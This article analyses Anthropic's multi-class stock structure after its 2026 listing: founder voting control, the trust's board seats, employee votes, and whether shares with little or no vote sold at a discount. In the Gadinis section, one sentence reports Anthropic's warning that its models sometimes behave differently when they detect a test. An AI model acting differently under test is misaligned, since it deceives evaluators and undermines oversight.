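Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's October prospectus with details from Lichtenberg and Rijo.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits | Conversion or end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Does not convert |
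| N | Mainly strategic investors | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale or transfer to an unaffiliated third party |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three co-founders have remained in the company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | Holders lose it if they join a competitor |
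| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None | No expiry date |

Only Class A and Class N shares are worth any money. Anthropic has given its Public Benefit Fund roughly 847 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company. These shares have no vote, so the gift did not give those who run the fund a say over Anthropic.

### How one share always carries 50.1%

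The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its votes rise and fall with the number of Class A shares so that they always make up 50.1% of the total. If there are *A* Class A shares, the founders' share carries

*A* × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

votes, or slightly more than all the Class A stock together. Anthropic has roughly 9 billion Class A shares, judging by the total outstanding and the known Class N stakes. The founders' share therefore carries about 9.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another 3 billion Class A shares, the figure would rise to about 12.05 billion.

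Suppose an investor buys 20% of the Class A stock, which would cost roughly $150 billion at the offer price. The investor would have 20% of 49.9%, or just under 10% of the general vote. The co-founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, so the votes would divide roughly as follows:

| Holder | Share of Class A | Share of the general vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-founders' company (Class F) | – | 50.1% |
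| Co-founders' own Class A stock | 19% | 9.3% |
| Investor with 20% of Class A | 20% | 10.0% |
| All other Class A holders | 61% | 30.6% |

The investor could not elect a director, even with the votes of every other outside stockholder. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

Founder control also makes the results of votes harder to interpret. If the founders' company supported a proposal and holders of 60% of the Class A stock opposed it, the proposal would still pass with 70% of the general vote. If the 40% in favor included all the co-founders' own shares, about three-quarters of the other Class A stock would have opposed the proposal. The 70% would look like broad support unless Anthropic also published the Class A result.

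### Any four of the seven

Founder LLC owns the Class F share. Its members are the Amodei siblings and five other co-founders: Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Any four members can decide how the company casts its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

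Dario Amodei has less power than some other founder-CEOs. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Elon Musk. Amodei and his sister need two allies among the other five founders to control the Class F vote. If those five agreed, they could vote both Amodeis off the board.

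If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. An investor with 20% of Class A would then effectively have 20% of the general vote. Such a deadlock can hardly happen on a yes-or-no question while all seven members take part, because one side will have at least four votes. It becomes possible if someone abstains, or if a departure leaves six members who split three to three.

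As members leave, a majority requires fewer people. Four must agree while there are six or seven members, and three while there are four or five. With three members left, two people could control 50.1% of the general vote.

### Who fills the seven seats

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four.

| Elected by | Directors |
| --- | --- |
| The trust | Reed Hastings (lead independent director), Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, and a fourth seat that was empty on 7 October 2026 |
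| The general vote | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (chair), and a third director whom Anthropic had not named by late September 2026 |

The founders' 50.1% vote and the trust's four seats are separate powers, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. The founders cannot use their majority to elect Class T directors, and the trust has no vote on ordinary stockholder matters. Together, the founders and the trust can choose every director without any votes from outside investors.

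However, the trust cannot fill all four of its seats on its own. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, and Zinner both report that one seat requires additional approval. The trust can therefore be sure of only three directors, one short of a majority. If the approval failed while the fourth seat was empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by the general vote.

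How much this approval requirement weakens the trust depends on who has to approve. If the founders do, the trust can have its majority only with the consent of the people it is meant to oversee. If independent directors decide, the requirement is much milder and might even help keep out an unsuitable candidate.

Even with all four directors in place, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's day-to-day management or strategy, according to the prospectus. They choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to train and release Claude. The founders are closer to these decisions because several of them are also executives. Brown, for example, is in charge of computing power, and Olah leads important research.

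### Why the sale of Class N stock does not threaten control

Google and Amazon together own about 3.7 billion Class N shares, which will generally gain votes if the companies sell them to outsiders. The founders' share prevents investors from using such sales to acquire the power that Anthropic withheld from the two companies.

If Google sold all of its 1.77 billion shares on the stock market, the number of Class A shares would rise from about 9 billion to 10.8 billion. The buyers would together have about 8.2% of the general vote, and the share held by the investor in the earlier example would fall from 10.0% to 8.3%. The Class F share would still carry 50.1%. New voting shares therefore dilute the votes of other Class A holders, including the co-founders as ordinary stockholders, but cannot end the founders' majority.

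If Google and Amazon both sold their entire stakes, the buyers would have about 14.6% of the general vote. They still could not elect a director, and they would have no vote for the trust's four seats.

Conversion makes Class N stock easier to sell, because few buyers on the stock market would pay full price for shares without a vote when they could buy Class A instead. Neither Google nor Amazon can gain votes by moving its stake to a subsidiary, because conversion requires an unaffiliated buyer.

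The conversions would matter much more if the Class F share ended. The buyers of Google's shares would then have about 16% of the general vote instead of 8%.

### Who can now overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, and investors with voting shares had a say. That power has since moved towards people inside the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

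The employees' role explains why Anthropic created Class E stock. The stock has no value and no vote on ordinary matters, but Popular AI describes it as carrying a vote on specified protections. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E holders vote. The co-founders do not receive Class E stock, so they cannot give the employees' consent themselves.

This makes the employees a check on the founders, and possibly a good one, because they know far more about Anthropic than outside stockholders do and many of them joined because of its mission. But the founders are their employers, and most employees own stock that would lose value in a long crisis. If the directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, employees who wanted him back could join the founders in overruling the trust, instead of having to rely on a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

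Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock. The rule is clearly meant to keep people at OpenAI or Google from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also removes the votes of researchers who leave for another AI company because they disagree with Anthropic's approach to safety. Those who stay may be more inclined to side with the founders.

Outside investors cannot easily take the employees' place. Any change that requires a general vote now needs the founders' support, because all the other stockholders combined fall short of a majority. Stokel-Walker calls the structure "wickedly tricky" to change and writes that changing it takes substantial agreement from several parties. This protects the trust from a single hostile group, but less from an alliance of the founders and employees.

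Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T stock. According to KSL, the company explained in its prospectus that it needs to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to someone not bound by the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions would be a weak substitute for the trust, because they seldom force directors to favor the public.

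### Who can enforce the trust agreement

The trust agreement that Anthropic published in October answers an old question about which investors can sue the trustees. Sharma reports that, to sue under it, an outside stockholder or group of stockholders must have held at least 10% of the voting power for at least a year and must stay above 10% until the case is over. The 10% calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

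If there are 9 billion Class A shares, as estimated, the 10% needed to sue to enforce the trust is 900 million shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price. That is more than 37,000 times the $2 million of stock a stockholder needs to sue the directors for failing to balance the company's interests. Several of the world's biggest asset managers might reach the 10% threshold together, but one of them could end the lawsuit by selling too many shares. Investors who bought all their stock at the listing could not qualify before November 2027.

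The agreement's threshold is based on votes rather than equity, so Google and Amazon cannot use their Class N shares to reach it. This strengthens the limits on the two largest investors but also means they could not sue to defend the trust.

The voting trustees, Anthropic itself and the holder of the Class F share can also enforce the agreement, without meeting the 10% threshold. The founders' company can therefore take the trustees to court, although the trustees are supposed to be independent of management. It can sue only to enforce the agreement's terms, not merely because it dislikes a director they chose. Still, the trustees may be more cautious if the founders could sue them. None of these parties represents the public.

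### What is left for public stockholders

Public stockholders cannot win an ordinary vote, but they can sue Anthropic's directors under the public-benefit statute, ask to inspect the company's records and put proposals to its annual meetings. They could also block a charter amendment that worsened the special rights of Class A stock, because Class A would vote separately, without the Class F votes, and the co-founders own only about a fifth of Class A shares.

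Investors' other option is to sell their shares. A falling share price would not remove anyone from the board, but it would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling more shares, and it would reduce the value of its employees' stock. The listing let investors quickly punish managers financially, but it took away most of the investors' power to replace them.

### Charities' votes and the controlled-company exemption

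Each co-founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all did so from their current holdings, they would keep about 336 million shares, or 2.5% of the company, and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F share.

Rijo found that two irrevocable proxies in Anthropic's October exhibits let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. A proxy allows one person to cast another's votes, and whoever grants an irrevocable proxy cannot withdraw it. Without the proxies, gifts of Class A stock would ordinarily pass votes to the charities that received them.

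These votes make little difference to an ordinary decision while the founders' company has a majority. They would matter more in a deadlock among the founders, when the Class F votes follow those of Class A holders. If the charities owned 5% of Class A, Amodei could then effectively direct 5% of the general vote in addition to the votes from his own shares. The proxies would also matter more if Class F ended while they were still in force. Amodei holds them personally, unlike the Class F vote, so they could give him an advantage over the other founders.

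Anthropic's structure also exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules. The exchange treats a company as controlled if one holder or group has more than half the voting power to elect directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust, which elects a majority of the board. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for executive pay and board nominations, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

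Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, on its nominating and governance committee. Zinner reports that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote but must first notify this committee. Amodei therefore learns of an appointment before the trustees make it and has a chance to object. The trustees can ignore her objection, but they may prefer to avoid a quarrel with her.

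It is odd that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust and uses the exemption to seat one of the founders on the committee. Stock exchanges grant such exemptions because a controlling stockholder can look after its own interests. The trustees have no financial interests in Anthropic, and a more independent committee would probably suit their purpose better.

### When the founders have left

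The Class F share has no fixed end date. It would end only if five of the seven co-founders left Founder LLC and the membership stayed below three for 90 days, so the founders could keep control for decades, even if four of them left.

After that, Class A holders would have the whole general vote and elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The investor with 20% of Class A would have 20% of the general vote instead of 10%, and a coalition of large investors could win seats.

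The board would also become staggered, so stockholders would elect only some of the directors each year. According to KSL, the directors would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A board of seven would have two groups of two and one group of three. Under Delaware law, unless the charter says otherwise, stockholders can generally remove directors of a staggered board before their terms end only for a good reason, such as serious misconduct.

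Many companies once adopted staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly switched to electing every director annually this century. At Anthropic, the stagger would add little protection as long as the trust elected four of the seven directors, because a buyer who won every other seat would still be in the minority. It would be much more useful if the Class T stock no longer existed, because someone who bought most of the Class A shares would then need to win at least two annual elections to choose a majority of the board, rather than replacing all of it at one meeting.

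Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. It would be the strongest single group, since no other group would have a guaranteed majority of board seats or stockholder votes. But public stockholders would gain the power to defeat a merger or charter amendment that the trust's directors had proposed, which they cannot do today if the founders support it.

The trustees would also be more isolated, because they choose their own successors and can renew their terms without limit. The founders can now push back if the trustees neglect their work or appoint poor directors. Later, the trustees might have to rely mainly on one another to notice such failures, unless outside investors could assemble the 10% needed to enforce the agreement.

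### The case for founder control

Supporters of the arrangement can point to the founders' record. In their letter to investors, the founders say they held back Anthropic's most capable model until they had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They also resisted the Pentagon when many investors wanted a settlement. An investor who wanted Anthropic to put profit first would now have to persuade the founders as well as the trust's directors.

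The founders have known one another for a long time and have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. The Jerusalem Post quotes Anthropic's description of them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Sharing the vote among seven people reduces the potential harm from one founder's bad judgment, illness or departure. Their promise to give away most of their wealth weakens their financial incentive to put profit first, although 20% of each founder's stock would still be worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

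The trust already prevented stockholders from electing a majority of the board. If Anthropic had listed without Class F, outsiders could have filled at most three seats. They could have passed critical resolutions, but they could not have sold the company or rewritten its charter without a proposal from the board. Beyond the trust's protections, Class F mainly secures the Amodeis' seats, gives the founders the deciding vote on proposals from the board, and lets them defeat proposals from other stockholders.

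These effects may still protect the mission. The trust has often been slow to fill its seats, and three outside directors could have formed a majority with one sympathetic trust appointee. The founders' votes make such a majority much less likely. They also provide a second safeguard if future trustees are careless or too close to investors. This argument depends on the founders continuing to care about the mission, because the Class F share would work the same way if they stopped.

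### The case against it

Wise finds it worrying that as few as four people can control the general vote. He argues that public stockholders must take the founders' suitability on faith, because no number of their votes can change the arrangement. The four also choose three directors, can overrule the trust with the employees' help, and can sue the trustees through the founders' company. This gives the people the trust oversees more ways to pressure it than investors have.

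Founder control can also shut out stockholders who want more caution. Reuters cites Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through his votes. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise issues such as children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. If Anthropic's stockholders asked for stricter testing of new models before release, four founders could defeat the proposal as easily as a demand for higher profits.

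Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, but the practice is spreading. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

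These returns suggest that founder control does not usually ruin stockholders. They do not show that it helps them, because investors are more likely to accept weak voting rights in a company that already looks exceptional. They are also no evidence about safety, since a share price can rise while a company takes risks whose harm would fall on other people.

Anthropic is not fully comparable to an ordinary founder-led company. Its founders elect only three of seven directors, while Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board. If the trust filled all its seats with independent people, those directors could dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes, at least until the founders and employees overruled the trust. The founders therefore face a real check on their power, but it depends on trustees who have not yet used it in public and on employees whom the founders manage.

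### What governance specialists would add

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, accepts that the structure shields Anthropic's directors from the stock market, but thinks this alone cannot fulfil the company's promises. He argues that Anthropic must also choose its principles, apply them openly, and detect and report its own failures. He rates the company well on the first two tasks but is more worried about whether it will detect and report failures. He writes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem long before outsiders did.

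AI makes this harder because even insiders may not know what the models are doing. Anthropic has warned that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, that it does not monitor every use of them, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Directors protected from investors could still approve a dangerous release if nobody had given them accurate information. This is a good reason to judge Anthropic's governance by its monitoring as well as its votes.

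Law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangements were "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Speaking about OpenAI, nonprofit law specialist Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because it does not have to publish much. Anthropic must now publish far more than it did as a private company, but its board and trust minutes remain private.

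Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, wants companies to decide in advance who can stop a release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the company's Risk Report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems already create similar dangers.

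This gives the trustees an explicit veto when competition is most likely to tempt the company into taking a risk. The veto does not cover a release that management justifies in another way, such as by arguing that its safeguards are sufficient. It is also less secure than the trust's right to elect directors, because it comes from a company policy that the board can change after consulting the trustees. Sharma suggests that boards also calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, and require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

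## What investors paid for shares with little or no vote

Investors should offer less for Anthropic's shares if they expect its founders or trustees to cost the company money, or if they wanted a vote and did not get one. It is hard to tell whether investors did offer less, because nobody has ever been able to buy Anthropic shares without the limits on investor control.

Limits on investor control could lower share prices in two ways. Shares without a vote might sell for less than Anthropic's voting shares, or all its shares might sell for less because no outsider can remove the people in charge. Suppose investors would pay $100 a share if Anthropic had ordinary shareholder control, but only $92 for its voting Class A stock and $91 for its non-voting Class N stock. Comparing the two classes would show a discount of about 1%, but not the $8 reduction that applies to both.

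### What a vote is worth

A small stockholder's vote almost never decides anything, so its value lies mainly in what someone else might pay for it. If there is a 10% chance that a bidder in a fight for control will pay 20% more for voting shares than for non-voting ones, a vote adds about 2% to the price of a share.

Economists measure what investors pay for votes by comparing the prices of two traded classes of stock in the same company that have similar claims on profits but different votes. Differences in growth or management cannot explain a gap in price, because both classes are stakes in the same business. Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson (1983), in *The Market Value of Control in Publicly-Traded Corporations*, found that the class with more votes cost about 5.4% more on average at 26 American companies. Zingales (1995), in *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, found an average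 premium of about 10% in the United States in the 1980s, with larger premiums where a fight for control was more likely. He had earlier found a premium of about 82% in Milan, where controlling owners could more easily enrich themselves at other stockholders' expense.

Nenova (2003), in *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights and Control*, estimated the value of a controlling block of votes at 661 companies in 18 countries. The block was worth about 2% of a company's value in the United States and about 36% in Mexico, and the strength of legal protection for investors explained much of the variation.

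At Anthropic, a Class A vote should be worth very little, because a bidder who bought votes on the stock market still could not elect a director. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a close comparison because its founders also control most of the votes. Before Google issued non-voting shares in 2014, it agreed to compensate their holders if the shares traded at least 1% below the voting ones over the first year. They did, and Google paid about $522 million. The gap has since been small, and the non-voting shares have sometimes traded above the voting ones.

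Researchers have a harder time studying whether founder control lowers the price of a whole company, because they have to compare different businesses. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies with two classes of stock were worth less when insiders had more votes, and more when insiders had a larger claim on profits. This is a bad sign for Anthropic's stockholders, because the founders have about 59% of the general vote but only about 13% of the outstanding stock. Their stake would fall to about 2.5% if they gave away what they have promised.

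Other research is more favorable to unequal voting. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that the advantage faded over the following years. In Jay Ritter's figures on technology listings, companies with more than one class of stock also did better over the first three years. In all these comparisons, founders who kept control may have had better companies to begin with.

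### FTX's forced sale at $30 a share

The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. Dario Amodei has said that he sold FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, non-voting shares. Anthropic had sold stock to other investors months before FTX's sale, so there was a recent price to compare with what FTX received.

According to court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, FTX first agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, or $29.97 each. An Abu Dhabi firm took more than half, and the trading firm Jane Street bought $100 million worth. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reported that FTX sold the rest about two months later for $452 million, at $30 a share. Notice.co puts the main price in the Series D, Anthropic's latest round at the time, at $30.0045. FTX's creditors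 therefore got almost exactly the price per share that other investors had just paid the company.

Even apart from the missing vote, there were reasons to expect FTX's shares to sell for less. FTX had to sell, and few buyers can take hundreds of millions of dollars of unlisted stock. The shares also came from an earlier, lower-priced round, so if Anthropic had failed, their holders would probably have had first claim on only about $11 a share, compared with $30 for the Series D.

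FTX paid $500 million for its stake in Anthropic, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, and the two sales of that stake raised about $1.3 billion in total, according to crypto.news. A commenter in the online discussion *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic* had guessed that the shares might be non-voting and had thought it would be very hard to recover their full cost.

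These sales are good evidence against a large discount for non-voting stock, but they cannot rule out a modest one. FTX and the buyers may have used the Series D price as a benchmark. If Anthropic's shares had really been worth $33 by the second sale, a price of $30 would have been a 9% discount. The missing vote, the bankruptcy or the difficulty of reselling the shares could have caused it. The shares may also have gained votes when FTX sold them, as Class N shares generally do now, in which case the buyers gave up no voting rights.

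The timing of the sale cost the creditors far more than any discount. FTX sold about 44.6 million shares, equivalent to 446 million after Anthropic's later ten-for-one split. At the 2026 offer price of $83, those would have been worth $37 billion.

### Different investors in the same rounds

Companies often divide a funding round into sub-series when investors receive different terms. Notice.co's pre-split prices show whether investors in each sub-series paid the same amount.

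| Series | Price per share | Equivalent after the 2026 split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (2021) | $2.57 | $0.26 |
| B (2022) | $11.23 | $1.12 |
| C-1 and C-2 (2023) | $11.23 | $1.12 |
| D-1 and D-3 (2024) | $30.00 | $3.00 |
| D-2 (2024) | $27.00 | $2.70 |

Some Series C shares had votes and others did not. If that was the difference between C-1 and C-2, investors without a vote paid full price. But the two sub-series may have differed in some other term instead.

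FTX apparently got no discount in the Series B either. Series C investors, some of them with votes, paid the same price, $11.23 a share, a year later. At that price, FTX's $500 million would have bought about 44.5 million shares, very close to the number it later sold. This match supports the share price, which comes from Notice.co, but other figures from that source look less reliable. Its total for the Series B is $981.5 million, well above the $580 million usually reported.

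The D-2 shares are the only ones in the table that cost less than others in the same round. They were exactly 10% cheaper. Convertible notes are at least as likely an explanation for this discount as a missing vote, because they commonly turn into shares at a fixed discount to the next round as a reward for lending early.

The price Google paid in April 2026 is harder to determine. An unofficial site for investors, anthropic-stock.pages.dev, reports that Google invested $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. Two months earlier, Series G investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, including the $30 billion they were investing. If the $350 billion was Anthropic's value before the Series G money, Google paid the same price per share as those investors. If it was the value of the whole company in April, Google paid about 8% less. The name of Google's stock, Series G-2, suggests that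 it paid the same price.

In either case, Google's shares more than doubled in value when Anthropic raised its next round in May. A voting investor who bought at the Series G price in February made a similar gain, so Google's gain isn't by itself evidence of a discount of more than half for having little or no vote. The price was probably low because Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly, and perhaps because Google was also offering computing capacity.

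Anthropic's Series H combined $15 billion that Google and Amazon had committed earlier with money from financial investors, and Anthropic announced a single valuation of $965 billion. This suggests that Google and Amazon did not get a large discount, though a small one would not have shown up in the valuation. At 5% off, for example, their $15 billion would have bought stock worth $15.8 billion, and the extra $0.8 billion would have been less than a thousandth of Anthropic's value.

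### How Amazon valued stock without a vote

Amazon has to estimate the value of its Anthropic stock for its accounts. It based its 31 March 2026 valuation on the Series G, Nolan reported. In the next quarter, it recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its non-voting preferred stock, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

By 30 June, Amazon valued its Anthropic stock at $92.5 billion. That was about $56.30 a share if Amazon already owned the 1.644 billion split-adjusted preferred shares that it converted at the listing. The Series H price has to be estimated by dividing the $965 billion valuation by the number of shares at the time, including promised ones. Subtracting the 1.42 billion shares that Anthropic sold in November from the 18.14 billion counted afterwards gives about 16.7 billion shares, and so a price of about $57.70. On this estimate, Amazon valued its stock about 2% below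 the Series H price.

But Anthropic may have created the 847 million shares in its Public Benefit Fund after May. Leaving those out as well raises the estimated price to $60.80 and the gap to about 7%. Uncertainty about the share count therefore changes the result by about as much as the discount the comparison is meant to detect.

Even an exact figure would be weak evidence about what investors will pay. American accounting rules generally let a company revalue unlisted stock when the issuer sells similar shares, with adjustments for differences in rights. Amazon calculated its figure under those rules, and no buyer had to agree to it. Outside estimates of Google's stake are even less helpful. Nolan's figure of $135 billion is 14% of $965 billion, a calculation that assumes Google's shares are worth as much as everyone else's.

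### Strong demand at $83

Investors at the listing knew about the trust, the founders' share and the weak Class A vote, and still wanted more stock than Anthropic had planned to sell. The company had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, not counting the banks' option to buy more, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

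Some investors still thought the price was too high. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", citing uncertainty about Anthropic's competitive advantages and the size of its market. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion. An investor worried about losing nine-tenths of the purchase price has little reason to argue over a governance discount of a few percent.

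The private sale gives the most direct comparison between the classes. Google and six other companies paid $83 for each non-voting Class N share, the same price the public paid for Class A. Anthropic sold the Class N shares without registering them with the securities regulator, which usually means buyers must wait before reselling them on the stock market.

The investors may have had other reasons to accept that price. Google had an option to buy at whatever price Anthropic set for the listing, so nobody negotiated a separate price for Google's vote. Zinner also points out that nearly half of the money in the sale counted towards earlier commitments by Google and AMD.

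Suppliers also gain from Anthropic's spending. If Google thought Class N stock was worth 5% less than it cost, it overpaid by about $500 million on its $10 billion purchase, which it could easily make up through its profit on Anthropic's cloud contract. The price paid by an asset manager with no supply contract would have been better evidence of what the stock was worth to investors, but no such manager bought Class N stock in the private sale.

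### Shares that gain a vote when sold

Even without these side benefits, Class N stock should cost about as much as Class A, because it generally becomes Class A when sold to an outsider. When it converts, the buyer gets an ordinary voting share and has no reason to pay less. If the shares never converted, later buyers would want a discount, so today's buyer would pay less too.

A Class N holder therefore gives up only the use of the vote while it owns the stock. Suppose that use is worth 0.1% of the share price a year. A holder that plans to sell after five years should want a discount of about 0.5%, or 40 cents on an $83 share. A holder that never intends to sell should want a larger discount, but it could not have won a vote anyway because the founders were in control.

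Conversion also makes it harder to measure what the vote is worth. At Alphabet, anyone can compare the prices of voting and non-voting shares on any trading day. At Anthropic, only Class A trades on Nasdaq, and Class N shares generally become Class A before the public can buy them. The seven suppliers paid the same price as the public mainly because the two classes are nearly the same, so their purchases are very weak evidence of whether founder control lowers the price of both.

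### Trading since the listing

Anthropic's share price has moved too much to give a clear answer. Three articles report these movements: Constantin, Zinner and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026); AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026); and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

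| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| 23–27 November, lowest | $73.85 | –11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| Early December, close | $119.68 | +44% |

*Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) linked the first-week fall in the share price partly to Anthropic's governance and the supply of shares. Governance is a poor explanation for the timing, because investors had been able to read about the founders' control since September, and that control did not change when the shares then rose 62% from their low. Governance could still have held the price down throughout.

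SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, closed 19% above its offer price on its first day of trading in June, and Anthropic closed 17% above on its first day. The similar gains suggest that the banks had priced both offerings a little cautiously, but they do not show what either company would have been worth with a different owner in charge.

### Analysts' views of the founders' control

Some analysts did count insider control against the stock. In *Anthropic*, a June 2026 research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) listed events that would make him more or less favorable to Anthropic. The unfavorable events included unequal shares that gave the founders voting control and gross margins below 35%. The favorable ones included a "clean conversion" to public benefit status, although Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation since 2021.

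Rolfes did not estimate a discount, but his scoring system gives a rough idea of how much weight he put on governance. He gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for it and thought the prospectus could lower this to 5.5. Governance made up a fifth of his overall score, so the total would have fallen by half a point, from 8.2 to 7.7. At the $965 billion valuation, each point corresponds to about $118 billion, so half a point would be about $59 billion, or 6%. This is only arithmetic, since the market need not price companies in proportion to his scores.

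Before the founders' plan became public, Smalera (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1* that most technology companies ask stock market investors to accept extra votes for founders, whereas Anthropic would ask them to accept a trust. Anthropic eventually asked them to accept both. Axios expected the public benefit status alone to put off some investors, but did not estimate how much less they would pay.

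*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests a more unusual risk, that the government might be able to take control of Anthropic for far less than the company's value. Seizing a company with 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each would require about $200 million in compensation. At Anthropic, the founders' and trust's shares carry most of the power but have no claim on profits, so a court might find it hard to decide what they are worth. Investors who took this risk seriously after the Pentagon dispute would have a reason to pay less for Anthropic's stock, but there is no sign that many did.

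Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May, or 20.5 times its annualized revenue. They made that investment before they could have read about the founders' plan in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which appeared on 25 September. If investors had strongly disliked the plan, they might have paid a lower multiple in November. At the offer price, the company was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

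This makes a very large discount for the founders' share unlikely. But quarterly revenue lags behind current sales at a fast-growing company, so the true multiple in November was probably below 22. Investors also knew by then that Anthropic's margins had improved, which should have raised the price.

### Is Anthropic cheaper than OpenAI?

One could also compare Anthropic with similar companies. Rolfes published these figures in June 2026.

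| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78.1 |

Investors paid between 21% and 40% less per dollar of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI. This gap doesn't show that Anthropic's limits on investors lowered its price, because OpenAI restricts investors too, through a nonprofit foundation that controls its board. xAI had by far the highest multiple in the table, even though Musk controlled it.

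The revenue figures are not equivalent either. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through other companies' clouds, including the part those companies keep. Rolfes thought Anthropic's revenue might be only $25–35 billion after deducting that part and revenue from Amazon and Google themselves. Anthropic's valuation would then be 28 to 39 times revenue, higher than OpenAI's unadjusted multiple.

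The choice of month matters just as much. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $30 billion in April to $47 billion in late May, and the same valuation would have been 32 times the April figure. The comparison therefore depends more on the month chosen and on how the companies count sales than on who elects their directors.

### Looking for 5% of $965 billion

A 5% discount on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would be about $48 billion. Between the Series G in February 2026 and the Series H in May, the value investors put on the existing company rose by far more, about $520 billion. That is about $5 billion a day, so signing the Series H ten days earlier could have changed the price as much as removing the discount.

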